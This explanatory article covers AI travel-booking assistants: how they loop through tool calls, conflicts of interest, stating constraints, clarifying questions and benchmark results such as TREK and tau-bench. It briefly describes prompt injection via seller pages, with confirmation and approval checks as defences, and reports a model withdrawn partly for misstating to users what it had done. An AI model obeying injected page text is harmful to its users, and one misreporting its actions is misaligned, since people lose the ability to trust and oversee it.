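# Letting an AI assistant research and book a trip: reliability, incentives and approval

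## What delegating a booking involves

An AI booking assistant is a language-model system that searches for travel or other purchases on a user's behalf, fills in the forms and, if the user allows it, pays. Companies usually call such a system an AI agent, but "assistant" avoids confusion with a human travel agent. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that a chatbot answers questions and retrieves information. The user still has to act on the chatbot's answer, whereas an assistant can take those steps itself.

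*Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026) traces the idea of a software assistant that learns from its user to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who described one in 1994. Consumer versions that could operate websites arrived around the start of 2025 with OpenAI's Operator. Early users sometimes found it less efficient than doing the job themselves, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*. That July, OpenAI merged Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent. By late 2026, several of the largest technology and travel companies had assistants that could book travel.

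In an invented example, two people want to spend five nights abroad on a total budget of $2,400, and they must arrive before 6 pm on a Thursday. The budget and arrival time are hard constraints, so a plan that fails to meet either is useless to them. The hotel's location is a preference, because they would like to stay near the center but would accept a longer walk for a lower price.

Booking this trip takes eight steps. In the table, a seller is whoever supplies the flight or room, a platform is a site such as Expedia that lists many sellers, and an offer is one bookable option with its price and conditions at a given moment.

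| Step | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State the request | It turns the user's message into conditions and asks about gaps. | It reads $2,400 as the budget per person, or fills a gap with a guess. |
| Reach sellers | It opens the sites of airlines, hotels and platforms, or queries their data directly. | Some sellers refuse assistants, so their offers never come into view. |
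| Collect offers | It records flights and rooms with their prices and conditions. | A price leaves out bags or taxes, or changes before the booking. |
| Compare | It works out the all-in price, meaning everything the two will pay, and checks the hard constraints. | It sets a fare without a bag against a fare that includes one. |
| Choose | It settles on a flight and a hotel, or on a short list. | An offer wins because of its place on the page, or because someone profits from it. |
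| Approve | It stops and shows the user what it is about to do. | The user confirms a summary that omits the cancellation terms. |
| Pay | It submits the card details and the order. | It pays the wrong amount, or books twice after an error message. |
| Deal with changes | It watches for schedule changes, rebooks and asks for refunds. | The airline moves the flight, and nobody accepts responsibility for the hotel night. |

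A user can hand over some of these steps and keep the others. A reporter for Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales* did so in October 2025 with Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the search company Perplexity. The reporter searched for flights in conversation, picked one, and told the assistant to book it on the Southwest Airlines website, where the reporter was already logged in. The assistant selected the flight and fare class and entered the personal details. It paused for confirmation because the reporter had asked it to, and paid with a card stored in the reporter's Southwest account. A confirmation email arrived moments later. The assistant booked only one flight from one seller, and the reporter had already chosen the flight. The example trip requires more of the assistant because the flight and the hotel share a budget.

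### How a language model becomes an assistant

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can open a website or charge a card only through a surrounding program, which gives it a list of tools, such as "open this page" or "search flights", and describes what each one requires.

The work then runs as a loop. The model receives the request and everything gathered so far, and writes its next action as a tool call, a short command in a fixed format. The program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop pauses at an approval step until the user confirms a stated action, and ends when the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

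Suppose an early round finds flights at $1,240 for two, landing at 4:40 pm. That leaves $1,160 of the $2,400 budget, or $232 a night for five nights, and the assistant shortlists a hotel at $225. Several rounds later, the airline's baggage page shows that two bags cost another $140, which brings the plan to $2,505. The loop doesn't automatically make the model recheck the hotel, so the model has to detect, from a long record of pages and results, that the earlier choice no longer fits.

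That record mixes the user's instructions with whatever the sellers' pages contain. This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone places text on a page to make the assistant treat it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) warned of this risk at launch and described requiring the user to confirm consequential actions as one way to limit the damage. Meta's assistant, Muse, has another check. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, a separate "Sentinel" system runs alongside Muse and must approve anything it does before it reaches the internet.

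### Browser control and programming interfaces

An assistant can reach a seller through a web browser or a programming interface (API). In a browser, it reads pages, clicks and types on a website built for people. Through an API, it sends a request to the seller's or platform's computers and gets back structured data, with the price, currency and departure time each in a labeled field.

The great advantage of browser control is that the assistant can, in principle, use any site a person can, including sites that require a login. Google's version, auto browse, works inside Chrome. In Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), a Google director gives the example of planning a family trip by having the assistant open different airline and hotel sites to compare prices. With permission, auto browse can also sign in with the user's saved passwords, according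 to Google's *The new era of browsing*.

Booking this way is slow because every click or page load can take another round of the loop, and one hotel search may need a destination, two dates, a guest count and several filters. The assistant can also make a mistake at any of these steps. It may pick the wrong Thursday in a calendar, overlook a pre-ticked insurance box, or get stuck at a CAPTCHA. Many of these mistakes show up on the final checkout page, so a user who reads it closely can catch them.

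With an API, an assistant doesn't have to click through web pages or risk misreading them, and one request can return dozens of offers. But an API covers only the sellers connected to it, so the cheapest suitable hotel may be missing from the results without the user knowing. Details can also be missing or out of date; a fare may come without baggage terms, for example. Steve Hafner, chief executive of the travel search site Kayak, told Travel Weekly that an assistant could search dozens of suppliers on the web but would do better to query Kayak, which is already connected to them. He called this "a lot more efficient and commercially monetizable". The efficiency argument is plausible, though Kayak would gain from the arrangement.

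The products mix these routes. ChatGPT agent had a visual browser, a faster text-only browser, a command line and direct API access, and chose among them during a task. Google is adding support in Chrome for its Universal Commerce Protocol, a common standard for exchanging orders and payments between assistants and sellers, but Google's hotel booking service does not yet rely fully on it. Google's James Byers told PhocusWire, a travel technology news site, that the service's first version used "a mix of integration paths". A user seeing the finished list of hotels may therefore not know which route produced it or which kind of error to look for.

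### Failure or someone else's interest

Delegating a booking raises a reliability problem, because the assistant may try to get the travelers a good trip and fail. It also raises an incentive problem, because the result may favor a seller, a platform or the company that runs the assistant. Azhar points out that an assistant that works well ends up between its user and everything the user buys. Many companies would pay to influence an assistant in that position.

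Some of these interests are public. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Under Perplexity's partnership with Expedia, flight searches and bookings in Comet go through Expedia unless the user specifies otherwise. Both arrangements give a company a reason to prefer some outcomes over others, though they don't prove that users get worse trips.

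Telling the two problems apart is hard even for an attentive observer. Schwartz (2026) spent a weekend asking AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, about flights. He reported in *Google AI Mode Only Shows Links To Google Flights* that every link in the answers led to Google Flights, the company's own flight search. Google may have been steering users toward its own service, or it may just as easily have been linking to the source of its flight data, and the answers would look the same in both cases.

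The travelers in the example face the same difficulty. If the assistant proposes the $225 hotel when an equally good one nearby costs $190, it may have failed to load the cheaper hotel's page, misread a tax line, or had no connection to that seller. The $225 hotel may also pay a commission. A second search elsewhere would turn up the cheaper room but would not show why the assistant left it out. A user with one trip can't look for a pattern, but an auditor could look for one across thousands of bookings, since random mistakes should not keep favoring the same company. Even then, a consistent bias might come from a quirk of the model rather than from commissions.

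Asking the assistant is an unreliable way to find out what happened. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. A log is better evidence than the assistant's own account, and Meta promises a complete record of what Muse has done. Such a record can show that Muse never opened the cheaper hotel's page, but would not by itself show why.

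### What assistants could book in December 2026

OpenAI launched its current product, dots, on September 29, 2026. A dot is an assistant that works in the background, with its own computer and access to the apps the user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what it may do on its own. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among its tasks. On December 2, OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced.

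Korean reporter Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *먼저 챙기는 AI 비서 '닷츠'*, describes a four-day trial that included asking a dot, an AI assistant, to find transport and lodging for a weekend in the coastal city of Gangneung. The dot compared trains and rooms, checked how easily a traveler could get from the station to each lodging, narrowed the list to places on a bus route, and found the booking page. Seo's account covers the work up to choosing and doesn't describe any payment.

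Booking.com announced its own assistant, Lola, on the same day as dots. Lola books trips, concert tickets, restaurants and more, according to *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026). Booking.com both runs the assistant and sells rooms on its own platform.

Google's AI Mode lets users book hotels but not flights. Hotel booking is available in English in the United States, with payment through Google Pay. *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026) lists ten partners, including Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott. The hotel or platform, not Google, takes the payment and handles customer service. For flights, AI Mode shows prices from more than 300 airlines and travel sites, but the user buys the ticket on the seller's or platform's site. Byers told PhocusWire in August that Google was still looking at flight booking.

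Chrome's auto browse is less tied to partners. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists finding and booking accommodation among the feature's uses. Dsilva (2026) reported in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* that the feature reached Android phones in the United States in August 2026 for subscribers to two paid plans. Gemini Spark, another Google assistant, can do tasks on the web through Chrome using the user's logged-in accounts.

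Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, for people aged 18 and over. It books travel, fills in forms and negotiates, and it asks before buying anything. It can pay with a one-time card number so that the seller never sees the real one. Most uses are free. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the European Union on December 7 and gave a ski weekend in the French Alps as an example of what it can book.

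Perplexity's Comet can book flights through Expedia or, as the Southwest example shows, on an airline's own site. Anthropic's Computer Use, a more general tool, lets a model operate a computer's screen, so a booking would go through sellers' ordinary websites. *Computer Use Gains Momentum* described it in early 2025 as basic desktop automation.

### How many people plan and book with assistants

Surveys find that far more people are willing to plan a trip with AI than to let it book one. The surveys' sponsors often have an interest in the results, and the questions differ enough that the percentages are not directly comparable.

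An analysis by New York University's School of Professional Studies and the consultancy BCG found that 37% of travelers already used language-model tools built into online travel sites to plan and book trips, according to AltexSoft's *Are Travelers Ready to Pay and Check Out via Agentic AI Tools?* (2026). The figure combines planning with booking, so it does not show how many travelers let an assistant complete the purchase.

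Willingness to delegate varies widely with the survey:

| Who ran it | Finding |
|---|---|
| Expedia Group | 8% of travelers feel comfortable booking through an AI platform; 66% would not trust an AI assistant to buy or book for them |
| Phocuswright, a travel research firm | 32% of US respondents would let an AI assistant book flights or hotels online (April 2025) |
| Skift Research, part of a travel news company | 2% of US consumers would let an AI agent book on their behalf |

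Expedia's 66% leaves at most about a third who might trust an assistant to book, which is close to Phocuswright's 32% but far above Skift's 2%. Wording may explain part of the gap, since letting an assistant book a flight sounds like a smaller step than having an agent act on one's behalf. Expedia also reported that 68% prefer to book with a trusted travel brand, a result that favors Expedia because it owns several. None of these figures measures how many trips assistants actually booked and paid for.

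The size of the purchase probably matters too. Paul van Alfen, a travel payments consultant, told AltexSoft that people may let an assistant handle a cheap, low-impact purchase but will hesitate over a €5,000 family vacation. He expects assistants at first to do most of the searching and comparing but leave the checkout to the traveler. Existing payment and fraud checks can then stay largely the same. If the assistant pays, banks and sellers need proof that the traveler authorized the payment, and someone has to take responsibility for a wrong charge.

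## Stating the request

To tell whether a plan is acceptable, an assistant first has to turn the user's message into conditions it can check against real offers. Research on automated planning has a standard form for this, called a constraint satisfaction problem. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) apply it to travel in *ATLAS* and build a planning system of the same name around it.

### Variables, values and constraints

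The form has three parts, written P = ⟨X, D, C⟩:

- X is the set of variables, meaning the decisions to make: which flight, which hotel, what to do each day.
- D holds the values each variable may take. For the hotel, these are the offers that a search has found.
- C is the set of constraints. Each one names the variables it concerns and the combinations of values it allows.

A plan picks one value for every variable. It is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints at once.

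Suppose the assistant has searched for the example trip and found two pairs of flights and two hotels:

| Variable | Values found |
|---|---|
| Flights for two, with bags | F1: $1,380, landing Thursday at 4:40 pm; F2: $1,150, landing Thursday at 8:15 pm |
| Hotel for five nights | H1: in the center, $1,125; H2: half an hour's walk from the center, $1,000 |
| Plan for each day, Thursday to Tuesday | Sights, meals and rest, at times when the places are open |

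The constraints are then:

1. price(flights) + price(hotel) ≤ $2,400
2. landing time < 6 pm on Thursday
3. the hotel has a room for two on all five nights
4. Thursday's plan starts after the flight lands

The second constraint applies only to the flights and rules out F2. The first applies to the flights and hotel together. F1 with H1 costs $2,505, which is too much. F1 with H2 costs $2,380 and is the only pair that meets both constraints.

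If H2 sells out, the problem becomes unsatisfiable, meaning that no combination of the offers in D works. A third hotel that the assistant never looked up might still fit, so when ATLAS finds no solution, one of its components tries to identify the missing information and starts a new search.

### Constraints, preferences and unspoken needs

An assistant that confuses a hard constraint with a preference can get the example trip wrong in two ways. If it treats a central hotel as essential, no plan meets the requirements, and it tells the travelers their trip is impossible. If it treats the arrival time as flexible, F2 with H1 looks like the best deal because the hotel is central and the total is $2,275, but the travelers would arrive more than two hours too late.

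The definition in *ATLAS* doesn't help here because it counts stated preferences among the constraints a plan must satisfy. One remedy is to discard plans that violate the constraints and rank the rest by preference. To rank them, the assistant needs to know how much each preference is worth. If the request is only "near the center if possible," the assistant can't tell whether to spend another $25 a night. It can if the traveler writes, "We would pay up to $30 a night more to be in the center."

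Travelers leave some conditions out of the message. Choi and colleagues call these implicit constraints, and their examples are mostly common sense, such as ending a vacation back in the home city and including lunch on a day that begins with a 9 am arrival. A language model can supply these from general knowledge because they hold for almost everyone.

Personal needs are harder to infer. Luggage changes the price, and a traveler who can't climb stairs needs a step-free route from the street to the room, which rules out some hotels. A flight landing at 5:50 pm may meet the stated limit but still be too late for a child who goes to bed at 7:30. Once the user mentions a need like this, it becomes a hard constraint. Until then, the assistant can check a plan against every condition on its list and still propose a trip the travelers can't use.

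### When the request changes

Users also revise their requests, often because the first results show them what things cost. Choi and colleagues model the conversation as a sequence of problems, each with its own offers and constraints, and the final plan has to satisfy the constraints of the last problem.

ATLAS uses separate language-model components to search, list the constraints, propose a plan and check the plan against the list. After a change, ATLAS updates the list and first tries to build a plan from offers it already has. It searches again only if that fails. This saves time, but an assistant about to pay would have to fetch the prices again.

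To test this, Choi and colleagues held back some conditions of each trip and introduced them later in the conversation. When the conditions arrived over three turns, 32% to 34% of ATLAS's final plans met all of them, depending on the order. The figure for ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, was 15% to 17%. ATLAS's advantage appears to come partly from writing the constraints down. In a separate test with complete requests, removing the component that writes them down cut the share of plans meeting every hard constraint by 14.4 percentage points.

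Results were much better in a test with live web search in August 2025. ATLAS's share of fully acceptable plans rose from 26.1% to 83.9% after three turns, while ReAct ended at 58.9% and a single model without the division of labor at 27.2%. However, the feedback between turns identified the constraints each plan had violated. A real user would have to notice the violations first, and someone who never wrote down "two checked bags" may not notice that the price excludes them.

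Newer models still fail to preserve earlier conditions. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 simulated conversations in which travelers changed their plans, gave unclear instructions or ran into bad weather and closures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest overall, handled the first few changes well. But in conversations where the traveler's needs kept changing, its score for preserving earlier requests had fallen to 0.71 out of 1 by the fourth turn. It also scored higher on hard constraints (0.90) than on preferences (0.64), which it had to infer from a profile of the traveler.

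### Implied needs and impossible trips

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models act on needs that a request implies but doesn't list. The benchmark has 800 trip requests set in an invented but consistent world of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. Most requests describe the travelers with one or more of 13 labels, such as "elderly travelers", "with pets" or "business travelers". Each label stands for a list of facilities that the assistant never sees. For elderly travelers, the hotel list contains elevators, grab bars, medical contacts and dietary breakfast options.

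Of the 800 trips, 267 are impossible. A third of these have a budget below the lowest possible cost, a third require a direct flight that doesn't exist, and a third name a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist. The assistant has to refuse these requests and give the right reason.

A program, not a language model, judges the answers. It looks up every booking in the database, adds up the costs, compares visits with opening hours and checks that the travelers have time to get from one place to the next. For implied needs, it checks whether the booked hotel, attraction or car has a facility on the list. Each solvable request also comes with a human-reviewed plan that gets a perfect score, so a failure can't mean the task had no solution.

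| Model | Solvable trips planned without a fault | Impossible trips refused for the right reason | Trips with an implied need unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 97.0% | 53.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.1% | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5 | 13.1% | 91.0% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 11.8% | 86.5% | 73.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 75.7% | 82.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 86.9% | 78.9% |
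| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.6% | 87.3% | 74.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.8% | 73.8% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.9% | 91.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9% | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2.6% | 28.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4% | 61.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.4% | 23.2% | 91.2% |
| Nova Pro | 0.0% | 59.9% | 89.6% |

The last column covers only requests whose description implies a need. Most of GPT-5.6's failures involve these implied needs. Its next most common fault, leaving too little time to travel between two events, affected 13% of trips. Qi and colleagues could not access Anthropic's Claude models from their location, so the table leaves out one of the main model families.

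The result on implied needs is more striking because the instructions said that the description of the travelers was a requirement and that the score depended on it, and told the models to work out for themselves which facilities were needed. The label was also explicit. Qi and colleagues note that a remark such as "my grandmother struggles with stairs" would be a harder test.

Even so, the 53.7% is a rough measure of how often a traveler would be badly served. Qi and colleagues chose the facilities themselves, and some choices are debatable. For instance, they count a hotel as suitable for photographers if it offers scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages. A more important problem is that a hotel needs only one facility from the list to pass. A hotel with Braille signs would count as suitable for a wheelchair user even if it had a flight of steps at the door. The rules also barred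 the models from asking the user questions, although one question would settle whether the traveler needs a ramp or a Braille sign.

The high refusal rates probably also overstate how well the models would handle ordinary requests, because the models' instructions listed the three possible reasons for refusing. In a real booking, a refusal alone would be of little use. If nothing fits the example trip, the travelers need to know that the cheapest suitable combination costs, say, $2,505, so that they can choose between a larger budget and a later flight.

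### Drawing out preferences

An assistant that is allowed to ask questions still has to ask good ones. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with simulated travelers, played by GPT-4o, who start with a vague request. When the assistant asks about something relevant, the traveler reveals a preference indirectly. For example, a traveler who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. If the assistant makes no progress for several turns, the traveler volunteers a preference.

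In the main test, the assistant could recommend one option each for the flight, hotel and other parts of the trip. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences (34%), including 26 percentage points from questions it asked. Gemini 2.5 Pro uncovered 30% and GPT-4o 27%, each with 24 points from questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash uncovered the fewest, 14%.

Guessing could still raise a model's score. When Qian and colleagues let the models recommend several options and counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, but the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. It covered more possibilities without learning more about the traveler. This can work for a short list that the user will read, but an assistant that books a flight has to choose one option.

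These figures describe models from 2025, and the simulated travelers reveal less than many real ones would. Later work has mostly used the same travel environment for other purposes, such as training models (*UserRL*, 2025). *Trip+* is the closest to an update, but it measures whether a model recognizes that it should ask, rather than how many preferences it uncovers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right kind of response (a plan, a question or a refusal) in 85% of all turns. In conversations built around unclear or conflicting requests, this fell to 77% at the unclear turn. After the traveler cleared up the confusion, the model still scored only 0.72 for carrying out the request.

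### Which questions are worth asking

Guessing can save the user time, since answering twenty questions may take as much effort as booking the trip. But Qian and colleagues rarely saw models ask too many questions. The models they tested tended to answer too early, and only about a quarter of the messages that the three best-scoring models sent to travelers concerned a real preference. Allowing longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many models repeated themselves or drifted off topic. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a similar habit outside travel, where models often commit to one reading of an ambiguous question and give a plausible answer that may be wrong.

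Decision theory offers a way to choose questions, which *Value of Information* (2026) applies to language-model assistants:

net value of a question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now − cost of asking

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question has a positive one.

Suppose the assistant thinks the two travelers are equally likely to check bags or not. F1 and the central hotel cost $2,365 without bags, which is within the budget, but bags would raise the total to $2,505, which is over it. The safe guess is therefore the outer hotel. But the travelers would pay $30 a night more to be in the center, and the central hotel costs only $25 more. If they have no bags, the safe guess leaves them worse off by $5 a night, or $25 over the stay. Since this happens half the time, the answer is worth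 $12.50 on average, and the assistant should ask if the travelers would pay less than that to avoid the interruption. Asking about their favorite airline is worth nothing, because only one flight arrives in time.

The numbers in this calculation are guesses, but the approach has some experimental support. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that REVOIR, an assistant that weighs questions in this way, outperformed the alternatives while asking fewer questions. The tests involved ambiguous questions and household tasks, so they don't show how large the gain would be in travel.

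*CAPTURE* (2026) gives a simpler threshold for decisions with two possible answers: ask when the chance of deciding wrongly is greater than the penalty for interrupting the user plus the chance that the user's answer is wrong, with all three on the same scale. If the assistant is 70% sure that the travelers have only hand luggage, it has a 30% chance of being wrong. With 5% for the interruption and 5% for a mistaken answer, it should ask. If it is 95% sure, it should go ahead. The threshold treats both mistakes as equally bad, but for these travelers going over budget is worse than a longer walk.

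A workable rule is for the assistant to ask when the plausible answers lead to different bookings and a wrong guess would be worse for the user than the interruption. It should look up anything it can find for itself, such as the airline's bag fee. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites research by Gulati and colleagues showing that the value of an answer depends on what information is missing and when the answer arrives. Dates and the number of travelers shape the whole search, so the assistant should ask about them at the start. The user can more easily answer a question about walking distance after seeing what a central hotel costs.

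The format of the questions also matters. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared typed questions with on-screen forms in four settings, including the UserBench travel environment. Typed questions tended to help models complete the task, while forms did more to improve the quality of the models' responses and their fit with each user's way of communicating. Giving the model both worked best in most settings. For the example trip, the assistant could use a short form to collect the dates and bags, and an open question to find out what would spoil the trip.

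### A written brief

A user can answer the most valuable questions in advance by writing a brief. It should state the limits, put a price on the main trade-offs and say what the assistant may not do. It also gives the user a list to check the final plan against. With the cities and dates filled in, a brief for the example trip could read:

> Find flights and a hotel for two adults, arriving on Thursday and leaving the following Tuesday. The total must not exceed $2,400, including taxes, fees, one checked bag each and any currency charges. Meals and local transport are separate. Our flight must land before 6 pm local time on Thursday. We don't need step-free access. We would like to stay in the center and would pay up to $30 a night more for that, within the $2,400, but we would accept a half-hour walk to stay within budget. If nothing meets these limits, tell us which limit is the problem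 and what the closest alternative costs. Do not relax a limit yourself. If something is unclear and would change what you book, ask us. Do not pay, accept a nonrefundable rate or add insurance or other extras until we have confirmed the exact booking.

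## How often assistants get a whole trip right

A clear brief removes one source of error, but the assistant still has to search, compare options and fill in forms without making a mistake that spoils the trip. The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of steps.

### Why long tasks fail more often than their steps

Suppose an assistant gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the odds at any other. Then it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. Booking the example trip by browser control could easily take 30 steps, counting every date, filter, fare page and passenger field.

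| Success at each step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An assistant that gets 98% of its steps right fails almost half of all 30-step tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would have to get 99.8% of its steps right.

In practice, the steps affect one another. If the assistant reads the $2,400 as a budget per person, every later comparison uses the wrong limit. Mistakes therefore cluster in some bookings, and more bookings have none than the formula predicts for the same average number of mistakes.

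An assistant is also more likely to get the whole trip right if it corrects its own mistakes. If it notices and corrects a share r of them, the chance that a step leaves a lasting mistake falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At 98% per step, an assistant that corrects four mistakes in five leaves a lasting one in 0.4% of steps, and completes 30 steps correctly about 89% of the time. This works for a wrong date in a search form, which the assistant can change. A nonrefundable payment may be impossible to undo, so the assistant has to catch its mistakes before it pays.

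### Checking each step

*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that writes down a condition before each action, such as having a hotel within the budget, and then checks whether the result meets it. If it doesn't, the assistant tries another action, and after repeated failures it replaces the rest of its plan. Using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this method produced acceptable plans for 61.7% of requests on TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks from 2024. ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, produced acceptable plans for 7.2% with the same model.

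Another cause of that gap is that the checking method offered the model only options that already met the constraints, so the model couldn't pick a hotel that broke the budget. AssistantBench, a set of questions that require searching the web, gives a better idea of how often repair matters. About 40% of the steps that eventually passed on that test had failed their check at least once.

The checks are sometimes wrong too. The model's verdict that it had reached its goal matched the correctness of the answer only 79% of the time on one set of questions that require combining several facts, and 60% of the time on another.

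Assistants also don't always fix a mistake when they get an error message. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* describes a run in which GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, tried to split a fare across gift cards, a certificate and a credit card. The amounts didn't add up to the price, so the booking tool rejected the order. The model resubmitted it dozens of times, getting the same message each time, until it hit the 200-step limit.

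Long tasks can also make a model lose track of the user's limits. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) suggests that a model pays less attention to the budget as search results and other text accumulate after it. Its system gives each day of the trip to a separate planner with a short record, while an ordinary program keeps the running total and rejects any choice that would exceed the budget. With the same model, training and tools, this system scored 8.67 percentage points higher than one that plans the days in sequence.

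That result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the short records and how much from the program. Still, the program is easy to add and does arithmetic reliably. In the example trip, it would have rejected the $2,505 plan as soon as the bag fee came in.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

An assistant that succeeds once may fail when it gets the same request again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged across tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because they can run tests and keep the version that works. For trip booking, pass^k is more relevant because a traveler can't book several trips and keep only the good one.

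To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those picks in which every attempt succeeded. If an assistant changes a flight correctly in 6 of 8 attempts, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so its pass^2 on that task is 54%.

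If an assistant has an 80% chance of success at every attempt, its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row, called pass^8, is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. But an assistant that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth also averages 80%, and its pass^8 is 80%. Most models fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's shopping tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally difficult for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

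A recent model shows an even stronger pattern on a different kind of work, data analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* gives models 80 tasks and runs each one five times. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the tasks right in all five runs. No model averaged more than 71.3% per run, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have succeeded every time on most of the tasks it got right at least once.

A traveler who runs the assistant twice and compares the results will often catch errors that come from chance, because the two runs will differ. But if the assistant misunderstands a baggage rule in the same way every time, both runs will give the same wrong price.

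*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that more capable models are not always more consistent. In airline tasks on Princeton University's evaluation site, one assistant with 73.8% accuracy scored 0.46 out of 1 for the consistency of its outcomes, while another with 59.2% accuracy scored 0.65 (Princeton HAL, *Benchmark*). An assistant with only 32.1% accuracy scored 0.69, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks.

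### Changing bookings for an airline

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who contacts an airline or a shop. The assistant talks to the customer, follows the company's written policy and uses a programming interface to look up and change records. The airline version has 50 tasks, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the assistant has to suggest canceling and rebooking. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result and searches the assistant's messages for required facts, such as a refund amount.

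The assistant in these tasks works for the airline. The scores show whether a model can handle bookings under complicated rules, but they are weak evidence of whether it would find a traveler a good deal.

In October 2026, Yano, Hirako and colleagues published scores for recent models in *J-tau*, using the English tasks and their own Japanese version. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has added a banking test, which it describes in *τ-knowledge*. The assistant has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents before it can act. The latest banking score in the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

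| Tasks | Date | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 attempts) |
| Airline | June 2024 | GPT-4o | 35% | – |
| Airline, in English | October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | – |
| Airline, in Japanese | October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | – |
| Banking | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| Banking | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
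| Banking | December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

Many of the remaining airline failures come from faults in the test. Princeton HAL found errors in 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys and instructions that contradicted the airline's policy. Later versions of the test fixed many of these, but Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and shopping tasks were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and never says which one to use, so the assistant can only guess which is in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95.1% of attempts at the 41 English airline tasks that needed no repair and 27.8% of attempts at the six faulty ones.

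Yano and colleagues also used a language model to classify the cause of each failure on the Japanese-language tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, failed 16 of 150 airline attempts. The classifying model attributed seven of those failures to GLM-5.2, five to the simulated customer and four to the test itself. If these classifications are correct, GLM-5.2 was at fault in fewer than 5% of attempts.

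Other flaws make models look better than they are. The original scoring treated an empty reply as a technical error and left the attempt out of the average if retries didn't fix it. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often returned nothing, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this rule and 28.7% once Yano and colleagues counted its empty replies as failures.

The grading program can also pass flawed attempts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant may return an item or change a booking without asking the customer to confirm and still pass. In tasks where the right answer is to refuse, any assistant that doesn't change the database passes, whatever it tells the customer.

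OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, runs the airline tasks continuously. GPT-5.1 led its ranking on November 20, 2026, with 80.0%, and more than 50 entries scored between 73% and 80%. OpenRouter uses a different model to play the customer, which is one reason its scores differ from those of Yano and colleagues. The simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early or reveals its hidden instructions.

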